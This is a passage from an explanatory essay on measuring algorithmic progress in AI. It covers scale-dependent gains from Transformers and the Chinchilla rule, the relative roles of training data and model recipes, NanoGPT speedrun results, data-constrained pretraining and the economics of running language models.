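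As with Gopher and Chinchilla, this gain exists only at constant compute, since the better-balanced model needs almost nine times as much text.

### Rebuilding the total

The pieces can now be multiplied. At the 2023 budget, they come to:

| Change | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
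| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The split between the first two rows depends partly on the balance of parameters and data chosen for each model. Here the LSTM has a good balance, while the first Transformer has Kaplan's poor one. If both had a good balance, the gain from the Transformer alone would be about 1,300.

A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is 2.1-fold a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.83-fold. At their rate, eleven years of progress would come to about 93,000-fold, or 28 times what the experiments explain. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at 6.5-fold because they treat the 22,000-fold estimate as covering 2012 to 2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for about nine years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, errors in their own exponents or many small untested improvements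 could fill the 6.5-fold gap.

Gundlach and colleagues also changed the total between versions of their paper, from 6,930 in the abstract for the 2026 ICML conference to half that in their latest revision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the older figure. The part that does not depend on scale is 2.6 in both versions, or only 9 per cent a year.

### How far the curves can stretch

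The largest of these experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times that. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM, which would need about 3,360 × 1.3 × 10²², or 4.4 × 10²⁵, FLOP to match the 2023 Transformer. Nobody has trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

Small errors in the exponents have a large effect when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25 per cent narrower or wider, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the 22,000-fold estimate, so the experiments cannot rule it out. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule supplied most of the gain throughout.

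The total also depends on the compute budget chosen. Chinchilla, released in 2022, used about 45 times as much compute as the budget Gundlach and colleagues chose for 2023. At Chinchilla's compute, their curves imply a total of roughly 12,000. Because the gain depends on scale, it differs for every model, so there is no single historical figure.

The LSTM's exponent is the weakest part of the evidence. The Transformer's agrees with a separate study by Porian and colleagues, who found values from 0.092 to 0.106, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. They tried adding a second layer, which made the LSTM worse at every size, and dropout, a common technique for training LSTMs, which also made it worse. Still, their LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, which may have held it back, and researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers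 well. Their test of SGD, a simple, older optimiser, shows how much tuning can matter. SGD did very badly when each training step used more than 128 passages, but came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW with smaller batches and high momentum. If better tuning similarly improved large LSTMs, the Transformer's advantage would shrink.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the four refinements inside the Transformer as constant gains because the old and new versions have nearly the same exponent. But an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.089 raises the gain by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the gain would double between the smallest experiments and the 2023 budget. They did not run a separate scaling experiment for every change.

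All of this concerns loss. It is harder to test whether gains on practical tasks also grow with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that would compare how much capability improved at several fixed compute budgets, but leaves it to future work.

### Progress compared with what?

Scale dependence is a problem for the idea of a yearly rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer adopted a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer and never changed the method again, but used more compute every year, its algorithmic efficiency measured against LSTMs would grow by 63 per cent a year. Measured against "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it would stay constant at a factor of 2.

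The 63 per cent a year in this example comes entirely from growth in compute, with no new discoveries. The Transformer's efficiency gain over LSTMs grows as the 0.39th power of its compute, so increasing compute about 3.5-fold a year is enough to produce that rate. When an estimate uses old models as its baseline, growth in compute can therefore look like a stream of new ideas. The efficiency gain is still real, since an LSTM would need that much more compute to match the Transformer. But a high rate of improvement over an old baseline is not evidence that current methods are getting better.

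The 0 per cent figure is less certain than the reasoning behind it, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts models are exactly twice as efficient as dense models at every scale. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with model size and training budget. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) also reports a growing advantage, and predicts that it can exceed sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. If the advantage does grow with scale, the same developer would show some growth even against dense Transformers, and scale-dependent changes would account for more of the total than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

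A commenter in a forum discussion of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* suggests why some studies found smaller gains. The commenter reads another paper as showing that using one in eight experts gives a threefold gain and one in 32 a sixfold gain, but that the models then need three or six times as many tokens per active parameter. Studies that give both designs the same amount of text would therefore miss much of the benefit. Part of the benefit also depends on having more text, so it would not be available at constant data.

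Algorithmic gains can also shrink with scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses evidence that newer optimisers, such as Muon, lose some of their advantage over AdamW as models grow, and may lose it entirely.

### A separate test at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already distinguished "compute-dependent" advances, which help mainly at large scale, from "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to a 20- to 50-fold increase in training compute. The lower figure comes from comparing it with the best earlier system for translating English into French, and the upper from comparing it with an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, which uses a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy. Ho and colleagues'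 central estimate for the Transformer was 7.2. A scale-dependent gain would produce some of the spread between 7.2, 50 and 352, although the tasks and the comparison models also differ.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how many training steps each variant needed to match the final loss of a plain version:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
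|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same arithmetic faster, so it should have almost no effect on this measure. Multi-query attention shares some of the model's calculations to save memory, and sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the earlier tokens.

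Sanderson and colleagues present these results as support for their two categories, but the support is partial. Multi-query and sparse attention did less harm in the larger model, but they did not help at either size, so the experiment did not show a gain from a compute-dependent method. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment tested only two sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished improving, so it is hard to know whether that decline would continue.

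Their results also conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains overlap. If the three gains did not overlap, they would multiply to 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, and the measured combined gains were only about 5 per cent lower. The two groups tested different combinations, so perhaps some components overlap and others do not. Both groups agree that an ordinary improvement is less than twofold.

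### Since 2023

Gundlach and colleagues tested methods only up to 2023. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, covers some later methods. Entrants race to train a small model to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Most of this 31-fold gain came from existing ideas. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that entrants took directly from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and only 1.6 to ideas they invented.

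Gundlach's follow-up essay, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, averages the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. This estimate is one of the few that come close to holding data, model size and performance fixed, and nearly all of the gain was a real reduction in operations.

The essay points out that an earlier version of the paper's results gives almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But that rate covers 2012 to 2023, and much of it comes from the switch away from LSTMs, which happened before GPT-2. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both sources cover, the changes in the paper account for a gain of only 2.85-fold, while the contest's rate implies 6.8-fold. The gap probably arises both because the experiments missed some useful methods and because the contest rewards tricks that work only on its own small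 model. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, but developers have since used Muon, which came out of the contest, in large models such as Kimi K2.

### Small developers

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they would expect from a decade of better chips. The scaling exponents imply that a developer with a hundredth of a rival's compute gets about a sixth of the rival's benefit from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

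That describes the past better than the present, because nobody now has to choose between an LSTM and a Transformer, and a small developer can copy a published architecture for free. A new scale-dependent method would widen the gap again, while gains that are the same at every scale help all developers equally. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, finds that scale-dependent progress would not change its results, because the effect is the same as rescaling one of the model's growth rates. Small developers can also improve in ways these experiments exclude, by training on better text or on larger models' answers. This may be why Mertens and colleagues found rapid gains among small developers while Gundlach and colleagues found slow ones.

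### If compute stopped growing

If compute were frozen, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing, and developers would have to rely on new methods that work at their existing scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to proposals for a legal limit on the size of training runs. Some of these proposals assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so any fixed limit soon becomes ineffective. At that rate, after about two years developers could stay within the limit and match a run that would have needed ten times as much compute when the limit was set. This would take about five years at the contest's rate of 1.6-fold a year, and 27 years at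 9 per cent a year. Forethought therefore sees less need to restrict research as well as compute. But it is more pessimistic about plans that let compute grow while restricting algorithms, because a method that is a hundred times better at large scale is hard to overlook.

The compute needed to find a method is a separate question from the gains it brings. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 methods in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed even under a limit of GPT-2's training compute or eight H100 chips. This fits with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, in which the Transformer already did much better than the LSTM in very small models. A method that did worse in small models and better in large ones would be much harder to find.

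*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a more pessimistic forecast of progress without more compute. It assumes that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so slower growth in compute also slows discovery. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. This result follows from that assumption, which the paper describes as contestable.

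Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute, and that shortages of power or capital may eventually limit that growth. But because compute grew throughout, the history cannot show how quickly developers would have found better methods if it had not. Two large, scale-dependent changes in eleven years are also too few to predict when a third will come.

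## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text in all their experiments, but developers changed theirs over time. Between 2019 and 2025, public collections of web text became much larger and much better filtered, so some of the apparent progress in methods may be due to improvements in the training text.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo-2's, from the research institute Ai2. The oldest text collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which draws on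 scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will help a model most.

Each run used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and all models used the same tokenizer. For each combination and budget, Patel and Han searched for the best split between parameters and tokens. They scored the resulting models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They calculated compute-equivalent gains from these scores, using the older version's score as the target.

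At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text cut the compute needed 12.0-fold (1.51-fold a year), and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year).

### Why the two gains do not multiply

If the gains from newer text and a newer recipe were independent, a developer who adopted both would need 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44, times less compute. Patel and Han also measured the joint gain by comparing the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text. It was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over the six years. If both separate gains were measured relative to the 2019 combination, a developer who already had the 2025 text would have reduced compute only another 1.25-fold by replacing GPT-2's recipe with OLMo-2's.

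Noise probably does not explain this. The joint rate is 1.49 to 1.65 a year within one standard deviation, or 11- to 20-fold over six years, but multiplying the low ends of the two separate intervals still gives 26-fold.

Patel and Han do not explain the shortfall, but there are two plausible causes. Newer recipes and cleaner text may partly fix the same problem, if a better optimiser and better normalisation reduce the harm from junk text that a good filter would have removed. Scale may also matter. On the new text, a model trained with the old recipe needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the 2019 score, so the recipes are in effect being compared at a twelfth of the original budget, where scale-dependent improvements help less.

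Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because a formula with one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each text collection explains 88 per cent of the variance in the benchmark scores. This is a weak test, because such a formula can fit well even when the gains are far from independent. For example, a two-by-two table might have gains of 1 for the old combination, 3.7 for the new recipe alone, 12 for the new text alone and 15 for both. The joint gain is then a third of the 44 (3.7 times 12) that independence predicts. Yet if scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an additive formula explains 94 per cent of their variance. It fits well because the text alone accounts for most of the variance, so missing the interaction makes little difference. The scores in the real grid also come from one training run per combination, so some of the unexplained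 12 per cent is noise.

The results do support a narrower claim, that neither kind of improvement depends on the other, since newer text helped old recipes and newer recipes helped on old text. But the two partly substitute for each other, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first, as it did with scale and algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain if it is counted first and 52 per cent if it is counted second. The average is 72 per cent, so the gain still comes mostly from data, though only narrowly when text is counted second.

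### Small models and easy questions

The largest of these runs used about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's training compute, and Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less for bigger models. A small model has little capacity, so every bad page hurts it, whereas a large one may be able to tolerate a lot of bad text. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han say this works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. The problem is worse for developers who train on far more text for a given model size than would be best if only training compute mattered.

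Patel and Han also think that their experiment undervalues the recipes. Much research on models went into stopping large training runs from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming far too slow, problems that matter little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also leaves out better tokenisers and designs that make a finished model cheaper to run. It may undervalue data too, because it leaves out synthetic text and material written by paid experts, and most of the collections are selections from the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Patel and Han offer these limits as reasons why their joint rate is so far below Ho and colleagues' threefold a year.

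The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. One of the collections, the Pile, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, and little of that helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. It did much worse than the older OpenWebText, though a coding test might have reversed the order. The ranking of the recipes also depended on the measure. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's on the benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP but had a lower loss on a held-out collection of educational web pages.

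The 12-fold gain probably comes mostly from which pages the collections contain, rather than how much text they hold. OpenWebText is tiny by modern standards, at 9 billion tokens, and if the runs had exhausted it, part of the gain would have come from the new collection's larger size. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens. The quantity of text would matter much more for a model of Chinchilla's size, which needs 1.4 trillion.

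### The same recipe on different text

A larger set of experiments suggests that the benefit of good text persists well above this scale. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest that fixes the model, the training code and the number of training tokens at each of five sizes, and entrants choose only the text. They may filter a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl or, in a second track, mix in other sources. The models range from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest standard run uses about 1,100 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest.

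Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to find out which steps matter. They compared four existing collections and found that the best was RefinedWeb, which contains only filtered web pages, although two of the others also included "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia. Extracting the text from web pages with better software added at least 2.5 points to an average score over 22 tasks. The most important step was using a classifier to pick out good pages. Depending on the version of the classifier, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored anywhere from 35 to 44 per cent on MMLU. The best classifier they tried was a simple program that uses pairs of adjacent words and was trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad pages. Human judgements of quality were of little use.

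The finished collection, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 per cent of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of them scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much training compute, and the two were about level on a wider set of 53 tasks. The factor of 6.6 does not isolate the gain from better text, because the models differ in other ways and Llama 3 8B was trained well past the point that makes the best use of compute.

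The ranking of text collections seems to change little as models grow. Li and colleagues compared ten methods of choosing text at several model sizes. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. These correlations don't show whether the gains from better text stay as large, because all the methods could lose most of their advantage in a very large model and still finish in the same order.

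The contest keeps the number of training tokens constant, but that number leaves out the text that entrants discard. At every size, entrants who filter get about 57 times as much raw text as the model will train on, so they can discard nearly all of it. A developer who needs most of the web for one training run can't be as selective.

The benefit of filtering may shrink when filtered text runs short. *An Integrated Data Processing Framework for Pretraining Foundation Models* (2024) reports that a small GPT-2 trained on refined web pages needed 250,000 steps to reach the loss that the same model reached after 2 million steps on the raw pages. That is one-eighth as many steps, but the lead was marginal by the end of training. The researchers suspected that the model had gone through the refined text too many times, more than four passes.

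There may also be less to gain from cleaning pages that have already been filtered. *UltraX* (2026) describes a system that edits each document individually. The edited text beat unedited text on all five collections tested, including UltraFineWeb, but by only about 2 per cent on average across ten tasks. A 2 per cent higher score can correspond to a much larger saving in compute, so this does not prove that filtering has little left to gain.

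*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes more of the gain to how developers use their text than to the text itself. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, with under 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. Better text may explain only part of this tenfold difference, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times over, and with a poor balance between tokens and parameters. The essay puts the gain from quality alone at two to four times, well below 12. This is a loose guess, because OpenAI never published the details of that training run. Part of the gap between the two estimates may arise because Karpathy used a 2024 collection, while Patel and Han's last one is from 2025.

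### The same text with different methods

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun cannot choose their training text. The rules, set out in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), fix the chips, the stream of training tokens and the target, which is a loss of 3.28 on held-out pages from a web collection called FineWeb. Entrants can change the architecture, the optimiser, the number of passages per step and nearly everything else, though the main track limits the model to about 124 million parameters in use for each token.

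The amount of training text isn't fixed, because entrants can stop as soon as their model reaches the target. By early 2025 they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 3, and the number of tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Time fell 15-fold and tokens almost 14-fold, so nearly all the speedup came from learning more from each token. Jordan estimates that the Muon optimiser alone made training about 1.5 times as efficient in its use of text.

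Some of these gains carried over to a larger model. In October 2024, when the record was nearly four times as fast as the starting point, Jordan applied the same methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much.

Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 seconds to its current 6.7 in October 2026, a larger proportional reduction than all the other records since January 2025 combined. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. The machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, go through 37 billion tokens of training data and build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from works including *Moby-Dick*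 and *The Merchant of Venice*, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, while the record-holding model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The record before it also used an n-gram table, which had 84.6 million rows. That record cut the time from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, using the table together with lower-precision arithmetic, a shallower model and a new set of optimisers.

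The total gain since the 45-minute start is now about 400-fold, but the last sixfold step is poor evidence of progress at constant data. The table is built from about 50 times as much text as the entrants of early 2025 used in training, and it stores information from that text outside the network. Brunborg found a very fast way to use more text, and the time saved is real. But anyone who measures yearly progress by the contest's times will now count that saving as better learning from the same data.

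A separate track of the contest comes closer to isolating the effect of the method. The text and architecture are fixed, and entrants compete to train in the fewest steps by changing only the optimiser, the training schedule, the starting values of the parameters and a few other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI coding agents that did roughly 10,000 runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

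### A fixed amount of text and unlimited compute

Developers may soon care more about using less text than about using less compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year pretraining compute grows fourfold while the stock of web text grows by 3 per cent. They therefore fixed the text at 200 million tokens and varied everything else, including model size, the number of passes over the text and total compute.

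Answering this requires separating unique tokens from repeated passes over them, which most scaling laws don't do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) writes the number of training tokens as D = U × N_E, where U is the number of unique tokens and N_E is the number of epochs (passes over those tokens). Kim and colleagues hold U constant. They define data efficiency in the same way as compute-equivalent gain. If the old method would need D′ tokens to match the new method's performance with D tokens, the gain is D′/D.

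With the standard recipe, more compute soon stops helping. After too many passes, or with too many parameters, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim and colleagues found two remedies. The first is much stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew:

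L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

N is the number of parameters in billions, and 3.43 is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on this text. The second remedy is an ensemble, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the limit the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

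| Recipe | Best estimated loss | Estimated data efficiency | Data efficiency of the best actual run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The last column is safer because the estimates assume infinitely many, infinitely large models. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar ratios. Their fitted curves predict that the advantage will persist with more text, though developers now train on thousands of times as many tokens as they tested.

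These gains take a great deal of compute. The best single model had 1.4 billion parameters and made eight passes over the 200 million tokens, using about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A developer with that much compute and plenty of text could follow the Chinchilla ratio and train on about 6.7 billion fresh tokens. Kim and colleagues got the benefit of about 420 million. Their method uses compute very inefficiently, so it makes sense only for someone who has run out of text.

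An ensemble also takes more computation to run, since every member has to process each token. Kim and colleagues avoided much of this extra computation by using an ensemble of eight models to generate more training text for one small model. The small model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the computation. In a separate mathematics test, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain. But only the single model used the default settings, so the figure includes the benefit of better tuning.

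The NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest run by Q Labs, now pursues the same goal. It fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and has tracks with different amounts of compute, one of them almost unlimited. sdpmas reports in *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total performed as well as a standard model would with 1 billion tokens. The ensemble had 180 parameters for every training token, whereas Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter.

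The BabyLM challenge uses similarly small amounts of text. Li and colleagues describe its Loose track as being for models with 125 million to 220 million parameters, trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens. They list it among contests about choosing data, so a good result can come from better text as well as a better method.

### Is "algorithmic progress" the right name?

Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, argues that forecasters should count data separately instead of using "algorithmic progress" for everything that compute does not explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Beren attributes nearly all of the difference to the training text. Developers have moved from random web pages to large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills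 that benchmarks test. Beren compares this to tutoring a child relentlessly for one exam, and suggests that Llama 2 may well do better on material that benchmarks don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

Beren also proposed settling the question by training models on each combination of old and new recipes with old and new text, at fixed compute, and bet "very substantially" that the text would matter more. Patel and Han's results support that prediction, but at a small scale and on the kind of test most likely to favour it.

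Some objections to Beren concern what counts as algorithmic progress, and others concern the evidence. One reader replied, in effect, that data progress still counts. A developer who needs 12 times less compute saves the same money whether the reduction comes from a new optimiser or a new data filter. A filter is also an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and the best ones came from research much like that on optimisers.

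The evidence from loss is less favourable to data. Gundlach and colleagues explained most of Ho and colleagues' total with changes to the model and to the balance between parameters and tokens, which seems to imply that better text contributed little. Another reader pointed out that this may result from how progress was measured, since loss on ordinary web pages would hardly improve if a developer added thousands of worked mathematics problems. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the paper measures only loss and does not claim that data explains the remaining gap or the broader improvement in models' abilities.

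The distinction matters most for forecasts, because anyone can apply a published architecture to any text, but filtering draws on a finite supply of web pages. Patel and Han warn that there is a limit to how much developers can filter, and they did not test whether synthetic text can replace what runs out. One of Beren's readers is unsure but thinks there is a substantial chance that companies will keep improving their data by finding skills that models lack, building training material to teach those skills and automating more and more of that work. Patel and Han report a similar point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could test new text quickly by training models on it and measuring the results. If so, training data could improve faster even though the web does not grow.

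"Algorithmic progress" is a fair name for the results of Gundlach and colleagues and of the speedrun's optimiser track, where the training text stays the same. The term is misleading for yearly rates based on benchmark scores, because better training text probably accounts for more than half of the gain. Epoch AI's term, "software progress", covers both without implying that the improvement came from the learning method.

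## How do algorithmic gains make a model cheaper to run?

Developers can cut the cost of inference by fitting the same ability into a smaller model, or by running a model of a given size more efficiently. Both have helped make AI cheaper, though Gundlach and colleagues also credit competition and better chips in their study of prices.

### What a token costs

A chip does about two operations per parameter for each token, and it also has to fetch the parameters from memory. When it serves only one user, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic.

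Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the simplest case. Suppose a chip does F operations a second and reads R bytes a second from memory. The model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip works on b requests at once, which is called a batch. The chip time per token is then the larger of these two:

reading: p × N / (b × R)

arithmetic: 2 × N / F

A chip can read a model's parameters and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Batching reduces the reading per request because the chip fetches each parameter once for the whole batch, but every request still needs its own arithmetic.

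Meta's Llama 3 comes in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Erdil assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and in practice manages about 700 trillion operations and 2.5 trillion bytes a second. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the formulas give:

| | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data to read | 140 GB | 16 GB |
| Reading time | 57 ms | 6.5 ms |
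| Arithmetic time per token | 0.20 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Cost per million tokens, one request at a time | $31 | $3.60 |
| Cost per million tokens, about 280 requests at a time | $0.11 | $0.013 |

The larger model doesn't fit in one H100's 80 GB of memory, so several chips would have to share the work. The smaller model costs about a ninth as much in both cases, in line with its size. But processing 280 requests at once instead of one cuts the cost 280-fold, far more than switching to the smaller model does. Beyond about 280 requests, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so larger batches don't reduce the cost further.

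Real services charge well above the costs in the bottom row. In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips charged 20 cents per million tokens for the small model and 90 cents for the large one. Users want quick answers, so providers spread a model over many chips and use smaller batches, and the chips lose time waiting for one another. In Erdil's fuller model, which includes these delays, a sensible compromise between speed and cost for the 70-billion-parameter model is $0.70 per million tokens, about six times the arithmetic minimum. Reading a user's prompt costs about a third as much per token as writing an answer, by Erdil's estimate, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

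Long documents also make a model more expensive to run, because a Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for each new token it writes. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 GB for each new token, and batching doesn't help because each user has a different document. Erdil calculates that this reading alone would cost about $6 per million tokens.

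A chip's arithmetic speed is therefore a poor guide to how much AI it can serve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The same ability in fewer parameters

If a new model matches an old one with half the parameters, both the reading and the arithmetic fall by half. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly this has been happening. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, and calculate it in four steps:

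1. Train small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fit a scaling law for their loss on worked answers to benchmark questions.
2. Use larger, well-trained models to work out what benchmark score goes with each level of loss.
3. For any other model, calculate how many parameters the reference design would need to reach the same score after training on 1 trillion tokens. This is the model's effective size.
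4. Divide the effective size by the actual number of parameters.

They applied this to 29 open-weight models, before any post-training, on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density achieved so far doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. For example, four months after Mistral-7B, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched its performance with 35 per cent of the parameters. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. A later paper that tests the law puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or 11-fold growth a year.

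These rates are much faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, partly because the method fixes the reference models' training text at 1 trillion tokens but lets the models under test use any amount. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would therefore be 2.9 without any improvement in method. Density measured on benchmarks may not follow loss this closely, but the calculation suggests that it depends heavily on the amount of training text.

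Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training text. Tsinghua University's notice about the research lists model architecture and training algorithms alongside data processing. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that some developers tune their models to benchmarks or let test questions into the training text, which would inflate the trend.

### What fits on a gaming card

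Epoch AI took a more practical approach and asked how long it takes before someone can match a frontier model on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. In August 2025 it found an average lag of 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test | 7.3 months |
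| GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users choose between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from LG AI Research, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75. The lag is longest on the measure based on users' preferences. This may be because, as Epoch AI warns, small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks.

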